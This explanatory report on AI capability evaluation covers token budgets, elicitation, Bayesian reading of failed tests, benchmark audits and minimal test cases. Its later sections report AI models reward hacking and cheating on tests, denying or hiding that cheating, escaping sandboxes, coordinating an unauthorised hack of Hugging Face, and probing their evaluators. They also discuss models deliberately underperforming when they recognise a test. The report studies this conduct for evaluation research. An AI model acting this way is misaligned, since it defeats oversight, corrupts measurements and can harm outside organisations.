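Much of the evidence on larger budgets comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. In March 2026 it published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint project with Irregular, a security company. Each organisation ran models released by the end of November 2025 on its own private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, and both used compaction.

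About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Newer models kept improving at budgets where older ones had nearly levelled off. AISI cautions that its samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to estimate success rates precisely.

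McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended AISI's work to other subjects. They ran three Anthropic models and three OpenAI models on five benchmarks, using one simple harness and ten runs per task. The system could submit up to 999 answers in a run. In half the runs it learned whether each answer was right, and in the other half it learned only that the answer had been saved. This table shows the average gain from raising the usual published budget to the one they used:

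| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

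The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 tasks. The scoring was also generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even when the system had no way to identify the right one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks.

A later summary, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, reports gains of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 and 10 million tokens, and about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam up to 5 million. AISI doesn't say whether these are relative gains or percentage points. If the 22% comes from the same runs as the table, it must be relative, because the table's gain on that benchmark starts from a much smaller budget and is only 11.9 points. The 25% is probably relative too. It doesn't conflict with the table's small software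 gains, which start from already large budgets.

AISI also found that longer tasks need more tokens. For 289 security and software tasks, it compared the time a skilled person takes with the fewest tokens any system had needed. The relationship was close to proportional, with a power-law exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. (AISI's round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for an hour-long one imply a steeper rise, so they are best treated as rough illustrations.) A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. For example, no model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

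The token budget affects estimates of progress. AISI estimates time horizons like METR's, but for security tasks and at a success rate of 80%. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for one recent model, and from about 2 hours to 14 hours for the leading models. Across the past year's releases, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

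According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate goes beyond the data unless AISI has since added longer tasks. The paper also reports that without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. AISI keeps the low cap for tracking progress because it makes models comparable over time, and accepts that the results understate what the models can do.

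McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models made much better use of extra tokens on security tasks, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, but found little such pattern on the other three benchmarks. But *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found a negligible gain from a much larger budget for one model on Cybench, another set of hacking tasks. As described above, METR saw almost no change when it quadrupled the budget in Claude Code. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a system can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an exploit. This would explain the flat results on HealthBench, but not the negligible gain on Cybench.

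Readers often can't tell which budget a score depends on. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published sources for the benchmarks they studied, and 42 of them gave no token limit.

### Memory, processors and time

An agent can run out of memory or processing power as well as tokens. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), the same Claude model attempted Terminal-Bench 2.0 in the same harness with six different allowances of memory and processing power. The strictest setting shut down the workspace as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended amounts for the task. The model scored 6 percentage points higher under the most generous setting, which had no cap, than under the strictest.

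Up to about three times the recommended amounts, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes, which fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of runs. Scores barely moved, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, scores rose by almost 4 points while crashes fell by only 1.6 points, so the system must have been solving tasks it couldn't solve before. For example, on one statistics task, some models begin by installing many standard software packages. With little memory, the installation crashes before they have written any of the solution, whereas a model that writes the mathematics from scratch can still pass.

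The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 percentage points. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups are known to match. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since used Anthropic's method to set resources for version 4.0. Every task now gets eight hours, and leading models rarely run out of time.

Time limits may also explain some of the harness effects in the previous section. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) attributes most of a gap between harnesses on Terminal-Bench to the time budget, because a slower harness can catch up when given more time. An evaluator who finds that one harness beats another should therefore check whether the lead holds under a longer time limit.

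### Repeated attempts and the cost of a success

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A system that succeeds on 5% of attempts (p = 0.05) has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts (k = 20), since 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

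*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) turns this into money. The expected number of attempts up to the first success is 1/p, so if an attempt costs c on average, the expected cost per success is

c/p.

At $10 an attempt, this is $10/0.05 = $200, or infinite if p is zero. An attacker with a $200 budget still has a 36% chance of failing, and would need a budget of $450, enough for 45 attempts, to have a 90% chance of success.

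Both formulas hold only if p is the same on every attempt. Evaluators can easily break this condition by using a benchmark average as p. Suppose a system scores 5% because it always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others. Twenty attempts at every task would still give 5%, not the 64% calculated from the first formula. Using an average in that formula overestimates success whenever tasks differ in difficulty. Attempts at a single task can also fail together, because of a missing tool or a fault in the harness. In a real attack, the first failure might alert the defenders and make the next attempt harder.

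AISI gives a hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The larger budget would cover 25 short attempts. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success on every task, at least one would succeed 72% of the time, compared with 30% for the single long run. If the 5% instead came from solving the same few easy tasks each time, extra short attempts would add nothing, and the long run would solve six times as many tasks.

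Real benchmarks fall between these extremes. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that shared the same total budget, counting a success if any of the ten found the answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten short runs raised the score from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro they added less than 3 points, and on FrontierMath three of the newer models did worse with the split budget. A small experiment in *Interaction Scaling* (2026) found a similar result. On 15 hard coding tasks, separate attempts by Claude Sonnet 4 solved 80% with a budget of 1,000 tokens and 78% with 5,000. A loop that let the model revise its work after feedback solved 58% with the smaller budget and 93% with the larger one.

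Evaluators also have to decide how many successes to require. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes finding a solution occasionally from finding it repeatedly. To exclude lucky guesses, McFadyen and colleagues count a model as able to do a task only if it succeeds in at least two of five runs. A model with a 5% chance of success per run would meet this standard only about 2% of the time. The standard is sensible for judging whether a model is dependable, but a criminal may need only one success.

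Evaluators can also use the cost per success to choose a budget. AISI and Irregular found that as the budget grows, this cost first falls, because very short runs almost never succeed, and then rises as more of the tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success can be well below the one at which the hardest tasks become solvable.

### Elicitation

More tokens won't help a system that misreads its tools or refuses the task. METR published guidelines for dealing with such failures in 2024. The guidelines are meant to measure what a model could do if its users, or someone who had stolen it, improved it further by a plausible amount. Evaluators first give the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, and the best harness available. They then run it on practice tasks, find out why runs fail and sort the failures into three kinds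 before moving on to a separate set of test tasks. The examples below adapt METR's to a system that has to break in through the faulty login page.

| Failure | Example | What evaluators should do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious bottleneck | The system refuses the task, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fix it even during the final test, or count the run as a success |
| Real bottleneck | The system misunderstands how the site checks passwords | Try to improve it on the practice tasks, and accept failures that remain in the final test |
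| Trade-off | The system checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it in the final test too, or only on the practice tasks |

A failure is probably spurious if it keeps recurring in the same form and an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct it. A failure that reflects a trade-off is also easy to fix, but the fix may cause problems elsewhere. For example, telling the system to check its work less would save tokens on one task but cause careless errors on another.

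METR treats refusals as spurious failures because a small amount of fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) can usually remove them. This is reasonable if the worry is that someone will steal the model, or if the developer plans to release it for anyone to download. It is less reasonable for claims about ordinary customers who can't fine-tune the model, since the version they use will still refuse. Published scores often don't distinguish refusals from a lack of skill. Refusals are among the main remaining errors in Terminal-Bench 4.0, where both count against a model in the same way.

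Counting a spurious failure as a success is the weakest part of the procedure. A system that refuses at the first step might have failed at the tenth, so it is better to remove the refusal and rerun the task. METR says it had not yet run a full evaluation under these rules or confirmed that the three kinds of failure are distinct, and it calls its recommendations "informed and reasoned guesses". One of its safeguards still seems useful because it lets a third party read the records of the failed runs and check whether the evaluators classified them fairly.

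More recent work adds to the guidelines in at least two ways. OpenAI's 2026 playbook ties the amount of elicitation to the claim that a test has to support. AISI and its researchers address how large the budget should be, which METR left mostly open. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which a model stops solving harder tasks. McFadyen and colleagues use a simple check for whether a curve has levelled off:

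g = [S(B) − S(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2.

This measure converts the gain from the last doubling of the budget into a gain per tenfold increase, and anything below 1 percentage point counts as a plateau. By this measure, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million. A plateau is weaker evidence than a rising curve, because a limit on turns or a poor harness can also flatten the curve.

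### What a failure does to the odds

Bayes' rule shows how far a failed test should lower someone's belief that a system has a capability. Let C mean that the capability is present, and let s be the probability that the test would reveal it if so. Assume that a system without the capability never passes. Then

P(C | failure) = P(C)(1 − s) / [P(C)(1 − s) + 1 − P(C)].

Suppose the capability is as likely as not before the test. If the test would reveal it 90% of the time, a failure leaves a probability of 0.05/0.55, or 9%. If the test would reveal it only 30% of the time, the same failure leaves 0.35/0.85, or 41%. The starting belief matters too:

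| Probability before the test | After failing a test with s = 90% | After failing a test with s = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 7% |
| 50% | 9% | 41% |
| 90% | 47% | 86% |

The bottom row applies when there is already good reason to expect the capability, for instance because a slightly weaker model has it. In that case, a model that fails even a strong test is still about as likely to have the capability as not.

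The value of s depends partly on the number of attempts. Suppose a model with the capability succeeds on 5% of independent attempts. Five attempts would reveal the capability 23% of the time, so five failures lower a 50% prior probability that the model has it only to 44%. Twenty failures lower it to 26%, and 45 lower it to 9%.

More attempts can't compensate for a fault that affects all of them. If there is a 20% chance that something in the harness blocks every attempt, then s, the chance that a capable system passes the test, can never exceed 80%. An evaluator who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the system has the capability can't lower that estimate below 17%, however many attempts fail. Once s is close to its limit, testing in a second harness is more informative than another hundred runs in the first. Evaluators can check for such faults by giving the same test to a system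 that is known to have the capability. METR recommends a similar check, in which evaluators try the whole procedure on a familiar model and see whether the score is in line with expectations.

### Results and their assumptions

Some critics argue that evaluators who see only a model's inputs and outputs on a test can conclude nothing about its behaviour elsewhere without further assumptions. They give two deliberately unrealistic examples. In the first, a model passes because it is a table of stored answers to the test questions, and it can answer no others. In the second, a model fails because it recognises the test and hands each question to a weaker model inside it, while using its full ability everywhere else. In both cases the outputs would be the same as those of the model the evaluators think they are testing.

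The logic is sound, since no finite set of outputs settles what a system will do on a new input. But the same is true of any measurement, including a test of whether glass breaks, and the results can still be informative. Bayes' rule takes the assumptions as numbers, and they determine how much a result changes the odds. Suppose one reader thinks that a capable model would never hide its ability, so s is 90%. Another thinks there is a 50% chance that it would hide it successfully, which reduces s to 45%. If both start with a 50% chance that the model is capable, a failed test lowers that to 9% for the first reader and 35% for the second. Both have learned something from the test, and their remaining disagreement is about hiding, which other evidence can address.

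The argument also weakens conclusions drawn from failures more than those drawn from successes. If a system breaks into a machine it has never encountered, it was able to break into that machine, whatever the mechanism. Extending the result to other machines requires an assumption, but fresh tasks make it very unlikely that the system was only looking up stored answers. To conclude from a failure that the system lacks the capability, evaluators have to assume that the budget was large enough, the harness worked and the system was trying. The critics are right that evaluators should state these assumptions, and few do so when they publish scores.

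### Whether strong elicitation overstates the risk

The opposite objection is that evaluators can make almost any model look dangerous by giving it enough tokens, expert help and attempts, when few real attackers have those resources. This objection has some merit. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that results at large budgets are informative about well-resourced actors, while results at small budgets are informative about everyone else. Telling a system whether each answer is right can also be unrealistic. A hacker usually finds out whether a break-in worked, but someone using a model for an open-ended scientific problem may not learn for months whether its answer was right.

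However, at AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which many criminals could afford. Token prices also tend to fall, so a budget that only a government would pay for today may be cheap once a model has been in use for a few years. METR's target of plausible improvement already excludes unlimited elicitation.

The objection is also a poor reason to run tests with small budgets. If evaluators record when each success happened, a run with 50 million tokens also shows whether the system would have succeeded with 2 million, whereas a run stopped at 2 million doesn't show what would have happened later. The results for smaller budgets are approximate, because a system that knows its budget may pace itself differently. If evaluators publish the success rate at each budget, along with the costs, readers can find the budget that matches the attacker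 they are worried about.

Tests can also overstate capabilities for reasons unrelated to the budget. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, but the simulated network had no active defenders and the model started with access to it. AISI says that these results don't show how such models would fare against defended networks. Cutting the token limit wouldn't show this either, so AISI is adding active defences to its tests.

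## How tasks, graders and network access decide what counts as success

Adding defenders to a simulated network changes what a success means, and so do the wording of the task, the grader and the system's access to the internet. A pass supports a claim about an ability only if two conditions hold. The task must require that ability, with no other route to a solution, and the grader must accept every correct solution and no incorrect one. Faults in the task or the grader can raise the score or lower it, as these examples from the repair of a login page show:

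| Fault | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The task has another solution | The system downloads the finished repair from the project's public page | Raises it |
| The task has no solution | The test machine lacks a file that any repair would need | Lowers it |
| The grader accepts wrong solutions | The tests try an empty password but not a missing one | Raises it |
| The grader rejects correct solutions | The tests look for a function by a name that the instructions never mention | Lowers it |

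Grading a known solution wouldn't reveal the last of these faults, because the known solution uses the expected name.

A little arithmetic shows how much the grader matters. Suppose that a system solves a share p of the tasks correctly, and that the grader rejects a share f of correct solutions and accepts a share g of incorrect ones. The expected score is

S = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g.

With p = 60%, f = 20% and g = 10%, the score is 52%. A better system with p = 70% would score 59%, so a true lead of 10 points is measured as 7 points. The order is right, but only because f and g are the same for both systems. If the weaker system happens to use the function names that the tests require, its f falls to zero and its score rises to 64%, which puts it ahead.

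### Audits of coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro both turn past changes to real software projects into tasks. The system receives a description of the problem and the code as it stood before the change, but it doesn't see the tests, all of which its solution must pass. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved. The project's own programmers usually wrote these to go with their change. Other tests check that everything else still works. The weakness of this method is that the programmers wanted to check one particular change, so their tests may reject other changes that also solve the problem.

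SWE-bench Verified was meant to exclude such faults. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, published in February, of the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported.

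They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. One task asks for a diagram tool to read a certain kind of annotation, but its tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions. A working solution that uses any other name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

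The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI reviewed, which it chose because a strong model often failed them. That is 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI did not review. The audit was also much better at finding flaws that lower scores than flaws that raise them. A strong model will usually pass a task whose tests are too lenient, so such a task would rarely have been among the 138.

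OpenAI's description of the 82 flawed problems as "extremely difficult or impossible" seems too strong for many of them. In Liu and Han's tests without internet access, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code passed 458 of 492 tasks. Only 418 problems are outside the flawed group, so it must have passed at least 40 of the flawed ones.

The model may have guessed what the tests required from the conventions of each project. It may also have remembered the answers, since the projects are public and developers train models on public code. This is called contamination, and it occurs when tasks, answers or close variants appear in the training data or turn up during the test. OpenAI began to suspect contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that looked nearly impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled the parameter's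 name and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced exact details of some tasks or their solutions. Google's model did so for one task when given only its identification number. GPT-5 could see the answers while asking questions, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks in training. It doesn't show how much this raised their scores, and OpenAI's conclusion that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark is plausible but not measured.

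Contamination helps most on tasks with faulty tests. A model can solve a sound task without having seen it, but memory helps a great deal when the model would otherwise have to guess an arbitrary function name. In the formula above, f is therefore lower for models that have seen more of the benchmark, so faulty tests can change the ranking as well as lower the scores.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It then audited SWE-bench Pro and withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 for close review. In one review, AI investigators ran tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4%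 of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers looked at each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

Nobody closely reviewed the 445 tasks the filter passed, so the estimate leaves out any flaws the filter missed. On the other hand, people who review only suspicious tasks may become too ready to find fault. Including some unflagged tasks in the review would have helped with both problems.

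This audit also found flaws that raise scores. The engineers judged overly lenient tests to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the AI investigators in 4.1%. Lenient tests partly explain how the best public score could reach 80.3% when about 30% of the tasks are broken. That score means about 587 passes, but the engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so at least 105 passes were on broken ones. Tests that were mainly too lenient account for at most 69 of these. Memorization is a less likely explanation here than on SWE-bench Verified, because OpenAI found less contamination and no model could reproduce a complete solution. Many of the other broken tasks are probably unfair rather than impossible to pass.

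Others had already lost confidence in SWE-bench Pro. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis removed it from its coding index in mid-June, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Anyone who wants to know what a system can't do has good reason to read the failed tasks before raising the budget. If the tests reject every solution that a capable system would write, then s, the chance that the test reveals the capability, is zero at any budget.

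### Reward hacking and the rule for scoring it

In reward hacking, a system gets a high score without showing the ability being tested, by exploiting a weakness in the task or the grader. Unlike an ordinary fault, such a weakness affects the score only when a system looks for it, so the size of the error depends on the system's propensities as well as on the test.

Reward hacking can have a very large effect on measured time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates them. METR runs the AI system six times on each task, fits an S-shaped curve relating its chance of success to task length, and takes the length at which the curve crosses 50% as the time horizon. Before fitting the final curve, METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag runs that may involve reward hacking, and several people decide whether to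 rescore them.

OpenAI reports that the first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, caused more trouble. METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness. By cheating, METR means that the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under three scoring rules, each of which makes a different assumption about what would have happened if the model had not cheated:

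| How cheating counts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Assumption about an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | It would have failed |
| Not at all (METR discards the run) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | It would have succeeded as often as the remaining runs on similar tasks |
| As a success | over 270 hours | not given | It would have succeeded |

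Suppose a system attempts a task six times. It succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly twice and cheats twice. Its success rate is 2/6 = 33% if cheating counts as failure, 2/4 = 50% if evaluators discard the runs with cheating, and 4/6 = 67% if cheating counts as success. For any single task, these three rules give rates in this order, though some may be equal. If reviewers have caught all the cheating, the rate that honest attempts would have produced lies between the lowest figure and the highest. If they have missed some, even the lowest figure may be too high.

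Discarding the runs probably biases the result. A model may cheat mainly on tasks that it can't solve honestly, in which case the remaining runs make it look too capable. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval is so wide.

The three estimates differ by a factor of more than 20 partly because METR has few long tasks. The Decoder reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks were designed to take a person 16 hours or more. Beyond that length, there is almost no data to constrain the curve, so a change in the scores of a few runs can change the estimate a lot. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

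METR usually counts cheating as failure. This sensibly avoids exaggerating progress, but it is less cautious when the question is whether a model is dangerous. METR's guidelines on elicitation allow evaluators to count a refusal as a success, even though a refusal doesn't show them an honest attempt either. The best solution for cheating, as for refusals, is to remove the obstacle and run the task again, in this case after closing the loophole or stating the rules more clearly. METR thinks that prompts and task wording can affect how often models cheat. However, new runs take time, and a time-horizon evaluation already takes METR at least one or two weeks.

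METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research tasks. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but the time-horizon test provided little evidence for it.

### Forbidden shortcuts in hacking tests

AISI looked for similar behaviour in its hacking tests, where a system must break into a simulated target to find a hidden string of characters. Each task has rules about which machines the system may attack and how. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as taking a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules. AISI used a language model to automatically flag such actions in the records of the runs.

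All five models AISI tested tried to cheat in some runs, although nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's chart: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that weren't the target or tried to get the answer from the testing software.

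The GPT-5.4 figure comes from 475 runs. If the other models had about as many, differences of less than about 4 points could be due to chance, so the three OpenAI models can't be ranked. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and its rate of cheating, but five models from two companies are too few to rule one out.

These rates also don't measure how much cheating raises scores, because AISI counted attempts whether or not they worked. AISI reads the records by hand before publishing a capability result, and it believes no successful cheating has affected its published figures. The monitor probably missed some attempts, so AISI treats the rates as lower bounds.

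Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable alternative to reading the records. The models did not always admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning is only somewhat more helpful. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases.

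When a system passes a hacking test by forbidden means, it is unusually hard to say what the success shows. Suppose a system is meant to break into one machine and breaks into the grading software instead. It hasn't shown the skill the task was meant to test, but the break-in still matters to anyone worried about cyberattacks. The run should count as a failure in the task's score, and a wider judgement of the system's capabilities should include the break-in.

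Broken tasks can also encourage cheating. AISI misconfigured one task so that it had no legitimate solution. The model kept looking for other ways to get the answer and eventually tried to reach AISI's own evaluation systems from an outside service, which set off a security alert but did no damage. The result of such a task doesn't measure the intended skill. It may show how the model behaves when it is stuck, but evaluators who want to measure that should make the task impossible on purpose and isolate it properly.

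### Internet access and what a repair test measures

Internet access can change what a test measures even when the grader works correctly. The correct repairs for SWE-bench Verified are on GitHub, where the projects keep their code. Liu and Han searched the records of early runs with web access for commands that retrieved these repairs. DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the repair in 312 of 439 trials (71%), and Claude models had fetched it in 4 of 445. In all but two of the 312 trials, the DeepSeek or Qwen model went on to edit a file.

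Among the DeepSeek and Qwen trials, 96% of those that fetched the repair passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. The models chose when to look for the repair, so the 25-point gap isn't a clean estimate of how much it helped. The gap understates the effect if the models looked mostly when they were stuck, and overstates it if they looked mostly on tasks that were easy anyway.

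With the web open, a pass may show only that the system can find and apply a repair that someone else has written. That skill is useful for fixing known faults, but a pass is poor evidence that the system could repair a fault nobody has solved. Web access also makes models harder to compare. Given the same access, some models looked up answers while others mostly did the repair themselves, so a ranking from these runs would partly compare searching with programming.

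Liu and Han discarded the results and began to enforce the restriction in the network instead of relying on the prompt. Systems could then reach the model and a local supply of software packages, but not the rest of the internet. Eight of the 500 tasks had to be left out because grading them requires a public web service. A closed network prevents a system from finding answers during the test, but it can't remove what the model remembers from training. Addressing that contamination calls for new or private tasks.

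Testing some other claims requires internet access. AISI allowed it when running seven models on two simulated networks, because a capable human attacker would have it. Without it, the models could have looked less dangerous than they were. If a claim is about attackers with internet access, evaluators should provide that access and use tasks whose solutions aren't online.

### When the environment is less isolated than intended

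Evaluators can choose suitable affordances only if they know which ones the system already has, and in several cases in 2026 they were wrong about this. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents coordinated the attack over several days through a shared message board that OpenAI had not authorised. They therefore had at least two affordances they were not supposed to have: a way to reach outside systems and a way to work together.

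The Decoder reports, citing METR, that Anthropic has disclosed similar incidents in which agents left their sandboxes (the isolated environments meant to contain them) to cheat on tasks. METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies. AISI has disclosed an incident in which agents in one of its routine hacking tests took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

A success under these conditions can still show what the system can do with the access and help it had, but not what a single, isolated system can do, so the results shouldn't describe it that way. A failure is easier to interpret. If a system fails despite having more help than intended, it would probably have failed without the extra help too, unless it wasted its budget pursuing that help. Evaluators who discover such a gap also need to recheck earlier runs in the same environment, because other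 systems may have used it without causing a noticeable incident.

Information can leak into a sandbox even when the system being tested stays inside. In April 2026, AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox and tried to hide where it was running. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

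## Minimal working examples: the smallest test that still shows the behaviour

AISI's sandbox contained many details that could have helped OpenClaw identify its operators. To find out which ones did, evaluators could remove a few at a time and check whether the agent still worked out where it was. Programmers look for bugs the same way. If a program crashes on a long document, they delete pages and then lines until they have a single line that still crashes it. This is a minimal working example, the smallest test case that still produces the behaviour and that others can run. Programmers often ask for one with a bug report because it runs quickly and leaves few possible causes.

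AI evaluators do similar work, usually under other names such as oracle solvers, ablations, prompt counterfactuals and toy environments. They use small cases to check that an environment works, find the cause of a behaviour, or prove that a behaviour can happen.

### Checking the environment

The simplest check of an environment doesn't need an AI model. Evaluators first submit a known correct solution, which should pass, and then run an agent that does nothing, which should fail. In the login example, they would test the project's own repair and then the untouched page. If the repair fails, the task is broken or the grader is too strict. If the untouched page passes, a system can score without doing any work.

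Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, include the first check in their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which recommends an automatic "oracle solver" for each task. They also report results for a do-nothing agent on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. In τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks are deliberately impossible, such as a request to change a ticket that can't be changed. The grader counts these tasks as solved if the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that returns empty replies passes all of them. This agent scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 35%.

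Leaving the ticket alone is the correct outcome, so the grader isn't exactly wrong to pass the empty agent. But the task is meant to test whether a system can look up a ticket and apply the airline's rules, and the empty agent does neither. Evaluators could require the system to explain its refusal to the customer. At the very least, they could publish the empty agent's score next to the others, which would have made this problem obvious.

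Each check tries only one solution, so neither would catch the SWE-bench Verified tests that require an arbitrary function name, or a grader that accepts almost any activity. Zhu and colleagues found such a grader in CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark. For a type of attack that makes a database pause, the grader searched the log for the pause command but didn't check that the database had paused. Systems could pass by writing the command anywhere in a query, which inflated performance by 32.5%. Adding a few deliberately wrong solutions, and at least one correct solution by someone who hasn't seen the tests, would help catch these problems.

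Evaluators should also repeat the checks, because environments change. OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, relies on live websites. By the time Zhu and colleagues examined it, changes to those sites had broken 13 of its 46 browser tasks, and the benchmark understated the best open-source agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 points. Rerunning the known solutions would probably have caught this.

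### Finding the cause

Once the environment works, evaluators can use it to find out why a system behaves as it does. The procedure is as follows:

1. Define the behaviour precisely enough to count it.
2. Run the full environment several times and record how often the behaviour occurs.
3. List the elements that could be removed, such as files, messages and instructions.
4. Split the list in half and test each half alone. If one half still produces the behaviour, keep it and split it again.
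5. If neither half does, split the list into smaller groups and remove one group at a time. Discard any group whose removal leaves the behaviour in place.
6. Continue with smaller groups until the removal of any single element ends the behaviour.

Steps 4 to 6 are a simple version of delta debugging, an algorithm Andreas Zeller introduced in the late 1990s to shrink the inputs that make programs fail.

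Suppose a system is asked to repair the login page and instead deletes a failing test. The environment has eight removable elements: (1) a deadline, (2) an angry message from a customer, (3) an instruction that every test must pass, (4) a style guide, (5) the project's history, (6) a faulty test that no correct repair can pass, (7) a note that nobody reviews the changes and (8) an installation guide. The table leaves out some of the tests in which the behaviour disappeared.

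| Elements present | Does the system delete the test? |
|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | Yes |
| 1 to 4 | No |
| 5 to 8 | No |
| 3 to 8 | Yes |
| 3 to 6 | Yes |
| 3, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| 3 and 6 | Yes |
| 3 alone | No |
| 6 alone | No |

The instruction and the faulty test are both necessary to produce the cheating. The deadline and the missing review looked suspicious but made no difference. The evaluators should conclude that the system cheats when it can't follow its instructions honestly, but they don't yet know whether it would cheat on a task that has a solution.

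The procedure can miss causes that substitute for each other. If either the deadline or the angry customer were enough to produce the behaviour, removing just one would have no effect, and an evaluator might decide that neither mattered. The procedure can also stop at a case larger than necessary, since the behaviour might survive removing two elements together even if it disappears when either is removed alone.

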